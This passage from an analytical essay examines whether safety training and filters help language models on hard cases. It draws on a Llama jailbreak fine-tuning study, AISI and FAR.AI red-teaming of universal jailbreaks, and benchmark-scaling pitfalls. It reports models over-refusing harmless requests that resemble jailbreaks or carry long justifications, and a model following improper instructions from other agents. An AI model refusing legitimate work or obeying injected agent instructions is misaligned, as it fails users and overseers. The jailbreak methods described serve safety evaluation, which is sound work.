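Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in many ways, so OpenAI's results cannot isolate the effect of training on hard cases. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, came closer by giving the same two small models different kinds of additional training. The models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

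The researchers sampled 5,000 jailbreaks from a public collection called WildJailbreak and had each model answer every one 64 times. Three AI judges classified each answer by majority vote. The difficulty of a prompt *p* was its harmful rate:

hr(*p*) = number of harmful answers to *p* ÷ 64

About half the prompts never produced a harmful answer. This supports the claim that an arbitrary set of attacks wastes much of the training, because a model has little to learn from attacks it already resists. The researchers also dropped the few prompts that produced a harmful answer every time, five for the larger model and eight for the smaller one. Their method trains a model to imitate one of its own safe answers, and the model gave no safe answers to these prompts. This kind of training therefore cannot reach the most extreme cases, although Gupta and colleagues suggest that a safer model could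 supply the missing answers.

That left 2,388 prompts for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the hardest half of its prompts and another on a random half. The hardest half included every prompt that had produced harmful answers at least 9% to 13% of the time, depending on the model, so it was not very hard. Two more copies received the same jailbreaks alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, for example because they used role-play. The table shows results on separate test prompts from WildJailbreak, with the larger model first in each pair.

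| Additional training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5%, 20.1% | 22.4%, 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1%, 1.1% | 83.8%, 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1%, 0.9% | 78.6%, 91.4% |
| Hardest half with harmless prompts | 5.1%, 3.4% | 49.0%, 66.2% |
| Random half with harmless prompts | 7.9%, 6.8% | 30.0%, 52.4% |

Training on jailbreaks alone cut the attack success rate to between about 1% and 3%. Each model gave one fixed answer per test prompt, so the failure rates before and after training give a minimum for how many of the original failures were fixed. The larger model originally failed on 11.5% of the prompts, and after training on the hardest half it failed on 2.1%. Even if it had failed on all of those prompts before, training fixed at least 82% of the original failures. For the smaller model, the figure is at least 94%. If hard cases are the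 ones a model failed on before, training reached most of them.

However, attack training explains only part of the smaller model's improvement. When the researchers trained that model on ordinary harmless prompts instead, the success rate of attacks against it still fell, from 20.1% to 11.8%. The larger model did not improve with this harmless training.

As the models became more resistant, they also refused many more harmless requests. On the two sets of harmless lookalikes that Gupta and colleagues tested, refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose from about 5% to 32–55%. The models had largely learned to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak. This is the same surface-cue problem, except that the cue is the style of an attack instead of a charged word.

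Mixing in harmless lookalikes partly reversed the rise in refusals. On the two sets, refusals fell to between 30% and 51% for the larger model and between 52% and 72% for the smaller one, still well above their original levels. Attack success rose by two to six percentage points. On WildGuardMix, another collection of jailbreaks, the larger model kept little of its gain. Its failure rate was originally 3.2%, and after mixed training it was 2.9% when the model was trained on the hardest half and 4.4% when it was trained on a random half.

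Comparing training on the hardest half with training on a random half most directly tests whether concentrating on hard cases helps. Without harmless prompts in the training mix, the choice made little difference because both versions pushed attack success close to zero. With harmless prompts included, training on the hardest half left 35% to 50% fewer successful attacks than training on a random half, but it also produced more over-refusal. In the larger model, it prevented 28 more successful attacks per 1,000 jailbreaks and caused 190 more refusals per 1,000 harmless lookalikes.

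Which version is better depends on how common each kind of prompt is and how much harm a successful attack would do. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, with its easier attacks, may have taught the models to make a finer distinction. Both models are small and come from one family, so a much more capable model might make that distinction well even after training on the hardest attacks. The larger of the two recovered more of its helpfulness, which is at least consistent with that possibility.

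### The price in refusals

If a model can only answer or refuse, some trade-off is hard to avoid on ambiguous requests. A developer who moves the boundary between the two gives up either some safety or some legitimate help. Safe-completion training, the method of Yuan and colleagues, also lets the model answer at a general level and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists biology and cybersecurity as areas where this matters. OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, which it had trained to refuse, and ran internal controlled experiments. Safety improved in both comparisons, especially on dual-use requests, and the remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in more than its safety training. The improvement on these hard cases came from changing what the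 model was trained to aim for, without training against a stronger attacker.

OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings. It also made significant gains on self-harm and violence tests in which the danger emerges only from the whole conversation. A model would gain little on those tests by just refusing more messages that look alarming.

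This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI made Astra robust by making it refuse more requests, but it may be incomplete. The harmless requests in OpenAI's test include sensitive and easily misunderstood subjects, but over-refusal in the Llama experiment was worst on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. After training on the hardest half, the larger Llama model refused 84% of these prompts, compared with 32% of plain harmless ones. A test without such prompts would have missed most of the problem, and OpenAI does not say whether its test includes them.

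In more detailed biology results, again without the safeguards around the model, Astra failed on 0.2% of severe requests, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 3.0% of dual-use requests, down from 8.9%. It was slightly less helpful than Sol, refusing 2.2% of harmless biology requests compared with 1.1%, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, including refusals, where GPT-5.5's rate was 8.3%. Astra's failure rate fell by a much smaller proportion on dual-use requests, which are more ambiguous, than on severe ones, and this partly supports the pessimists' view.

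In cybersecurity, by contrast, Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but responded safely to a slightly smaller share of requests drawn from real chats (97.0% versus 98.3%). If Astra had become robust by refusing more cybersecurity requests of every kind, its score on the requests from real chats should have risen too.

OpenAI accepts part of the objection for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, noting that some of its higher robustness scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the larger GPT-6 Sol, and it also refused harmless biology requests slightly more often. As in the Llama experiment, the smaller model seems to have had more trouble telling attacks from harmless requests.

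Tests of the model alone can also miss refusals that come from other parts of the product. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company wanted in the long run, and might interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it judged high-risk. Some users may therefore meet more refusals even if the model's judgement has improved.

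Gains of this kind also do not pass automatically to the next model. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused in SecureBio's screening test did worse than GPT-6 Astra in a comparable setup. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, and a week later received updated versions to test, which OpenAI had repaired after hearing about this particular weakness. The variants shared one underlying model and differed in their safeguards, so the repair may not have involved any new safety training.

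## The view that gains go where developers invest

Training GPT-5.6 Sol to resist prompt injections did little for its resistance to biology jailbreaks. Supporters of the third view would expect this, because they think each kind of harm has its own hard cases, and that a model handles these better when its developer spends money and staff time on that kind of harm. A company that works hard to stop its model from helping with biological weapons may leave it almost as easy to misuse for fraud as before.

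The best-known proponent of this view is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building, testing and deploying them. AISI usually tests whole products, so "safeguards" covers both the model's training and the filters around it.

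### Expert time and universal jailbreaks

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful requests. Getting a model to say something offensive once does not qualify. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, explains that the concern is harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help at every stage, so a trick that worked only once would not be enough.

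The measure of difficulty is how long an expert attacker takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes the system nearly as useful for harm as a similar one without safeguards. A longer search suggests that the inputs that defeat the system are rarer, or less like anything already published. Expert time also has no maximum, so it can distinguish between two systems that both refuse every prompt on a fixed list.

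Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The result depends on the testers' skill, their experience with earlier systems and some luck, and a single search gives no margin of error. The metric also leaves out computer time. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) describes a test in which the testers used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As software takes over more of the search, expert time could fall even if the systems become no weaker.

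### Gaps between systems and kinds of harm

AISI published four comparisons of the time its experts needed, without naming the systems.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Recent systems from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One system, another kind of misuse versus biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
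| Open-weight system versus well-defended closed system | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The older system fell to an attack that was already public, while the tester had to invent one for the newer system. Blocking that one public attack could have been enough to turn a ten-minute job into one that took hours, producing the fortyfold increase. That would be a real improvement, but it would not mean that the newer system resists forty times as many attacks. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and harms are measured.

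The comparison within one system is better evidence for the third view. A model that is more capable in general, or that refuses more of everything, should be harder to misuse for all kinds of harm, so a thirtyfold gap within a single product must come from something specific to biology. AISI points to safeguards built for one kind of harm, such as an extra model that monitors conversations for biological misuse. But it also notes that some kinds of harm are easier to defend against because the information involved has few legitimate uses. Biology may be better protected partly because developers can block more of it without annoying their customers.

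Open-weight systems are a special case because anyone can download the model, easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix copies other people hold.

Davies recalls that people once hoped smarter models would understand when someone was trying to misuse them. To test this, AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The more capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Capability can even help an attacker if the model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not, much as GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

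This weak correlation counts against the idea that more intelligent models are automatically safer. It does not show that safety depends on investment instead, because the comparison did not measure investment. AISI's evidence on that point comes mainly from working with developers and seeing where they added defences. The competition also involved attacks on AI agents, so its results may not apply to universal jailbreaks for biology.

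A later study, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, compares developers by the estimated cost of jailbreaking their models. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and used it on four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cyberattacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak that worked in every area tested cost an estimated $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

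All four were among the most advanced models available in July 2026, so differences in capability can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to over a year of steady work on layered defences. However, the prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### AISI's results in 2026

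In May 2026, The Star reported that Davies's team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identifies the model as GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

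The six hours needed for cyberattacks is close to the time biological misuse required in 2025. That year, AISI could break one well-defended system in ten minutes for a different kind of harm. The change fits the view that gains go where developers invest, because OpenAI had meanwhile made cybersecurity a priority. It first classed a model as highly capable in that field in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every release since. The comparison is loose because AISI did not say which other harm took ten minutes or on which system.

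The next AISI result came in July, with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI reported jailbreaks over several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix them. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and jailbreaking did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. AISI expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to the ones OpenAI had worked to block.

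GPT-5.6 may still have been better defended than GPT-5.5. AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and could immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information. But AISI's result does show that FAR.AI's estimate of over $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol is the cost of one automated method, and that skilled people with inside information could succeed much sooner.

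AISI has published less about the newest models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI early access to the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks that would unlock prohibited help without making the model less capable. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguards had blocked their attempts. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block them.

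### What training and filters each contribute

AISI credits the improvement in biology to several changes, including safety training such as deliberative alignment, filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The fortyfold figure does not show how much each contributed.

The evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the filters' blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI made further changes. Nearly all the protection against this attack therefore came from outside the model. This may be partly deliberate, since OpenAI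 lets its models help with much ordinary security work and relies on the filters to catch riskier uses. The final result of zero shows only that OpenAI blocked an attack it already knew about.

On difficult test sets, the filters caught 94.8% of the biology cases they were meant to catch and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The two sets may not be equally hard, but biology's higher rate is consistent with AISI's finding that it is the best-defended area.

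The results for the model alone better fit the pessimistic view. Sol scored 98.1% for safety on cyber requests drawn from real use, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5. On the static cyber jailbreaks, its refusal rate was only two percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, well within the margin of error. So training improved how the model handled requests from real use but had little effect on its resistance to attack, although the jailbreak test may understate progress because it used jailbreaks aimed at earlier GPT models.

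Judging safety training by how well the whole product is protected can be misleading. AISI found the strongest protection in biology, yet GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused few of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks when tested without their filters. Anthropic has also relied on filters in areas it considers dangerous. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cyber request, they pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This protects against misuse without requiring any change in how Fable 5 itself responds. Anthropic also lists which cyber harms the classifiers are designed to stop and which they are not, so the uneven coverage is partly deliberate.

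Astra is the main evidence that investment in training can make a model itself more resistant to attack, as filters had done for the whole system. Its resistance to static jailbreaks improved in biology, violence and cyberattacks, but OpenAI may have trained it on attacks from all of these areas. The breadth of the gains therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the view that protection improves only where developers invest. Even the held-out attacker, whose methods were unfamiliar, may have sought kinds of harm that the training had covered. A stronger test of this view would leave one kind of harm out of the robustness training and see whether resistance to it improved anyway.

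There are hints that safety can decline in areas outside a developer's main concerns. On OpenAI's difficult conversations about gore (gratuitously graphic content), the share of safe responses fell from 87.7% for GPT-5.2 to 80.0% for GPT-5.5 and 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are consistent with a test of as few as 65 conversations, so chance could explain the last drop, and gore is far less dangerous than a weapon. Still, safety on gore did not improve as it did in cybersecurity.

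### Casual misusers and determined experts

AISI's fortyfold increase was in the effort needed to find a jailbreak. If a hard case is an input that defeats the model, this is barely a gain on the hardest cases, because the jailbreak for the newer system still succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the older system's jailbreak. How much the added effort matters depends on who is trying to find a jailbreak.

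The gain matters a great deal against a casual misuser, who types a request, tries a trick or two from the internet and has no special skill. Such a person can't do seven hours of expert work on a new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The protection still has gaps. Even with its safeguards on, Astra refused only 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, although that was up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and some of the answers may have carried little risk. If an expert finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. A casual misuser who meets a refusal can also switch to a less protected model, so the gain is largest for dangerous abilities that only the best-defended systems have.

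Safeguards delay a determined expert by about a day, which is a small obstacle for someone prepared to spend months on an attack. Once the jailbreak works, the system is nearly as helpful as one with no safeguards, so the hardest cases remain largely unsolved against such attackers. The seven-hour figure may understate the difficulty in practice, because OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, and few people are skilled at both jailbreaking and building weapons. But Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve, and believes the field is still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

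AISI nevertheless sees value in strong safeguards on the leading systems, because they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so weaker or unprotected systems will eventually be able to do what only the most advanced ones can do now. The delay gives governments and companies time to prepare.

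## How the choice of test cases and scale changes the answer

Some of the disagreement about hard cases comes from measurement. A model can look much safer than its predecessor because of how its developer picked the test cases. The same two scores can also show a large gain or a small one, depending on whether one subtracts them or compares the numbers of failures.

### Cases chosen because an earlier model failed

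The conversations in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are hard for the earlier models that handled them badly, but not necessarily for a new model.

Suppose two models each fail at random on 10% of 10,000 prompts. A developer runs the first model and keeps only the 1,000 prompts on which it failed. The second model fails on about 100 of these, so its failure rate on this supposedly hard set is 10%, against 100% for the first model. It looks ten times safer although it is no better. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one the next time.

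Running the first model again on the same 1,000 prompts fixes this. Its original failures happened by chance, so it now fails on about 100 of them too, and the second model's advantage disappears. Language models' answers usually vary from one run to the next, so some of the failures in a real test set probably also happened by chance.

Other failures are not random. Let *p* be the chance that the first model fails on a given prompt and *q* the chance that the second one does. A prompt enters the set with probability *p*, so the expected failure rates on the set are

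first model, run again = average of *p*² ÷ average of *p*

second model = average of *p* × *q* ÷ average of *p*

The table applies these formulas to three possible reasons for the first model's failures. In each row, both models fail on 10% of the original 10,000 prompts. The middle row assumes that both models have a failure rate of 2% on 9,000 easy prompts and 82% on 1,000 hard ones. The last row assumes that each model always fails on a particular set of 1,000 prompts and that the two sets are unrelated.

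| Why the first model failed | Failures when run again, out of 1,000 | Second model's failures, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 100 | 100 |
| Prompts that are hard for both models | 676 | 676 |
| Lasting quirks of the first model | 1,000 | 100 |

Rerunning the first model gives a fair comparison in the first two rows but not in the last, where the second model still looks ten times safer. If the developer had built the test set from the second model's failures, the first model would have looked ten times safer instead. Comparing the models on two sets, one built from each model's failures, would expose the problem, as would choosing the cases with a third model.

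Such a set can also miss most of a model's failures. In the last row, the second model fails on 1,000 of the original prompts, but the set includes only 100 of them because the developer discarded the other 900.

OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models and warns that they may differ from the scores at launch. It therefore seems to rerun the older models, which removes the part of the illusory improvement that comes from chance. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks in earlier system cards. If the cases date from before GPT-5.6 Sol, they should favour neither Sol nor GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also says that its datasets change over time, and it does not say which models' failures the current cases came from. Any cases drawn from Sol's failures would favour Astra.

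OpenAI tested factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. It measured how often a new model made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra did better than Sol on both measures. Repeating fewer flagged errors is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because a model that made as many mistakes as the older ones would still rarely repeat a flagged error if its mistakes were different. The measure of any error also counts new mistakes, but only in conversations where an older model had gone wrong.

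Revising a single test can also introduce selection. To see whether a model would follow improper instructions from other agents, OpenAI set up a simulated message board and repeatedly revised the test to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If OpenAI was checking its revisions on Sol, it would have kept the changes that made Sol follow the instructions more often. This probably does not explain the whole gap, which is very wide, but revisions tested on Astra might have brought out the behaviour in Astra too.

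### How developers replaced tests that had become too easy

Developers use failure-based test sets partly because their older tests are no longer informative. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks after its models scored close to the maximum on its Standard evaluations. A saturated test can still show that a new model is worse, but it has little room to show an improvement. OpenAI has since dropped two older prompt-injection tests for the same reason. For mental health and self-harm, it now reports results from conversations with simulated users, who adapt their messages to the model's replies, as a more demanding test than fixed conversations.

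Anthropic's standard test consists of single requests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of the harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% on a broader set of prompts in seven languages, whereas the earlier prompts were only in English. Anthropic judged the test nearly saturated and added a version meant to be harder.

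The standard test had about 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the harder test, Anthropic used a model to generate 140,000 English prompts, half harmful and half harmless, across 14 areas of its usage policy. It then rewrote them in various styles, making the harmful requests less explicit about their purpose and adding academic framing or long justifications to the harmless ones. For example, a question about how researchers measure unconscious bias became a question from a graduate student writing a thesis chapter.

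The table lists five models in order of release, using results that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The standard results cover only English prompts, to match the harder test, but they include a category on explosives that the harder test lacked.

| Model | Unsafe answers, standard | Unsafe answers, harder | Harmless requests refused, standard | Harmless requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
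| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.42% | 1.60% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.35% | 1.38% | 0.06% | 6.01% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.72% | 0.20% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.90% | 0.82% | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61% | 0.60% | 0.21% | 0.18% |

The disguised harmful requests in the second test were barely harder than the standard ones. No model's failure rate rose by more than 0.2 percentage points, and two models did slightly better on the disguised requests. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, unsafe answers fell by more than half on both tests. This would be good evidence against the pessimistic view if the second test had included the hardest cases, but it probably didn't, since every model was safe more than 98% of the time.

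Outside researchers found much harder disguises: Sonnet 4.6 failed on 9.2% of the requests restyled by Galisai and colleagues, about 15 times its failure rate on Anthropic's harder test. Their stricter judges may explain some of the difference, especially since Anthropic later found that the grader it had been using could pass moderate violations as harmless. Even so, the two tests give very different pictures of how Sonnet 4.6 handles disguised requests.

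Among the five models, Sonnet 4.5 refused the smallest share of ordinary harmless requests but the largest share of harder, elaborately framed ones. According to Anthropic, it tended to treat a long justification as an attempt to create false legitimacy. In one example, a user who claimed to be a medical student described an upcoming presentation at length and then asked about the common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, citing the detailed setup among its reasons, while Opus 4.6 answered. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, over-refusal rose from 0.04% to 0.21% on the standard test but fell from 8.50% to 0.18% on the harder one.

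Anthropic retired the harder test with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, about three months after introducing it. Recent models had quickly reached or approached the maximum on both halves, and the test had shown little that the smaller, handwritten set did not. Anthropic now relies on its policy experts to keep the handwritten set up to date. The episode suggests that automatically rewording many requests is not enough to make a test that stays hard, at least when the rewording does not depend on what the model gets wrong.

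### The same model with falling scores

The standard test changed as well. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of that model's system card. For its tests of Opus 4.8, Anthropic then replaced the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4 had tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale. Opus 4.6 gave more scores in the middle and so caught moderate violations that Sonnet 4 might have passed.

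These changes lowered the score Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.6 from 99.38% at its release in February 2026 to 98.18% in May and 97.71% in June. Its measured failure rate thus rose nearly fourfold, from 0.62% to 2.29%, with no new model or safety training to account for the increase. The changes to the test would also account for much of the apparent sixfold difference in failure rate between Sonnet 4.6 in February and Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34% in July.

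The shift is even larger in long conversations. In February, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately in 98% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. In May, it reported 70% for the same model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds). Between the two reports, Anthropic had changed the models that play the user and grade the conversation in its multi-turn tests, which made the simulated users more persuasive and the grading slightly stricter. The margins of error, 4 and 13 points, are wide but too small to explain the 28-point drop.

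Comparisons between models are safer within one system card, because the developer has normally used the same prompts and judge for all of them. The next table gives standard-test results that Anthropic published with Opus 5, all without a system prompt.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% |
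| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% |

The newest model, Opus 5, gave the most unsafe answers, although it refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8. Anthropic traced the extra unsafe answers mainly to questions about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where Opus 5 sometimes offered more practical detail than needed to reduce harm. In several areas, its failures also clustered in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or role-play. Adding the system prompt used on Anthropic's site raised its score from 96.34% to 98.54%.

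The models lost ground on the test Anthropic treats as standard, but this does not necessarily contradict the idea that safety gains are concentrated on easy cases, because that test no longer contains only easy cases. Every model in the table failed on it more often than any of the earlier models had failed on the version designed to be harder, so a developer's label for a test is a poor guide to its difficulty. Questions about drug use or restrictive diets are hard because a response can be partly useful and partly dangerous, and the finer grading makes such failures visible.

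### Points, failure ratios and log-odds

Even with a fixed set of cases, the size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a new model raises the share of safe answers from 99% to 99.9% on easy cases and from 30% to 50% on hard ones.

| Measure of the gain | Easy cases, 99% to 99.9% | Hard cases, 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.9 | 20 |
| Failures prevented per 1,000 requests | 9 | 200 |
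| Old failure rate ÷ new failure rate | 10 | 1.4 |
| Change in log-odds | 2.3 | 0.85 |

The same test results can show a larger improvement on hard cases or on easy ones, depending on the measure. The failure rate fell from 70% to 50% on hard cases and from 1% to 0.1% on easy ones. The drop was far larger on hard cases in percentage points (20 versus 0.9), but larger on easy cases as a proportion of the original failure rate (90% versus about 29%).

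The last row uses log-odds, a scale that statisticians often apply to percentages. If *s* is the share of safe answers, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). On easy cases the log-odds rise from ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) = 4.60 to ln(0.999 ÷ 0.001) = 6.91, a gain of 2.3. On hard cases they rise from ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = −0.85 to ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0, a gain of 0.85.

Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how many failures a new model will prevent, because multiplying the change in each group by its number of requests gives the number prevented. In the first section's example, where 90% of requests were easy and 1% were hard, a million requests would include 8,100 fewer failures on easy cases and 2,000 fewer on hard ones. The easy cases account for more of the prevented failures whenever they are more than about 22 times as common as the hard ones.

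The failure ratio is useful to someone who depends on a model for one kind of task and wants to know how long it will run between failures. On easy cases, the average gap between failures grows from 100 requests to 1,000. On hard cases, the model still fails on half of requests, so it remains too unreliable to depend on. The comparison reverses if one counts safe answers instead of failures, because safe answers rose by two thirds on hard requests and by less than 1% on easy ones.

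Log-odds avoid this asymmetry, since counting failures instead of safe answers only reverses the sign. They are most useful for asking whether training improved a model evenly across levels of difficulty. A common statistical model of test results assumes that

log-odds of a safe answer = strength of the model − difficulty of the case

If a new model is stronger by a fixed amount, its log-odds of answering safely rise by that amount at every difficulty, even though the change in percentage points and the ratio of failure rates vary. In the example, the log-odds rose less on hard cases than on easy ones. To match the gain of 2.3 on easy cases, the share of safe answers to hard requests would have had to rise from 30% to 81%.

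The choice of scale also affects the conclusion about Model B from the first section. Model B halved its predecessor's failure rate at every level of difficulty, but in log-odds it improved by 0.7 on easy cases and 1.8 on hard ones. If log-odds reflect what training changes, Model B improved most on the hard cases.

There is no proof that safety training works the way the statistical model assumes. Log-odds and failure ratios both become unstable when scores are near 100%, because a few errors by the judge can then double or halve the measured failure rate. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 all gave harmless answers to 100% of single harmful requests about child safety. With no observed failures, neither measure works for comparing these models. The instability matters much less on the hardest cases, where failures are common.

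### HealthBench from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Scores on HealthBench, a public test of how well and how safely models answer health questions, depend on which version is used. A grader marks each answer against a list of criteria. The Consensus version uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on, and models do very well on it. The Hard version is a subset on which the models available at the time did poorly. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. The scores measure quality as well as safety, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of safety training.

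OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer answer can meet more criteria without being more useful. The table shows adjusted scores for three models, and the last column shows the change in the unadjusted score.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Unadjusted change, GPT-5.5 to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 | −0.3 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 | −1.5 |
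| Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 | +0.4 |
| Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 | +11.0 |

From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the Consensus score stayed at about 95.5 and the Hard score rose from 31.5 to 36.6. In this case, the choice of scale doesn't change the answer. The Hard score rose by 5.1 points, its shortfall from 100 shrank by about 7%, and its log-odds rose by 0.23 if one treats the score as a percentage of safe answers. All three measures show almost no change on Consensus. This looks like the reverse of the pessimists' pattern, with progress on hard cases and none on easy ones.

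Most of the gain on Hard, however, comes from the length adjustment, which subtracts 3.92 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,289 characters, so it lost 2.3 points. Astra's averaged 1,697, so it gained 2.4. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 33.8 and Astra scored 34.2. Astra therefore met roughly the same share of the criteria in answers that were a quarter shorter. That is an improvement for readers who want concise answers, but it is not strong evidence that Astra can handle difficult health questions that GPT-5.5 could not.

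The flat Consensus score is also hard to interpret. Fewer than five points are left to gain, and the remaining failures could be persistent dangerous answers or mostly grading mistakes. A test can also reach its practical limit well below 100. OpenAI thinks the main version of HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models, although they score below 60 on it. Setup errors matter at this scale too. OpenAI revised all of Astra's HealthBench scores less than three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the original runs.

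Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra is cleaner because their answers were of similar length. Astra's unadjusted score was 3.1 points higher on Hard and 4.1 points higher on Professional, while its Consensus score differed by only 0.1 points. OpenAI trusts Professional more because it found that gains on Professional were much better at predicting gains on other health tests it had held back.

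## How attack success grows with repeated attempts

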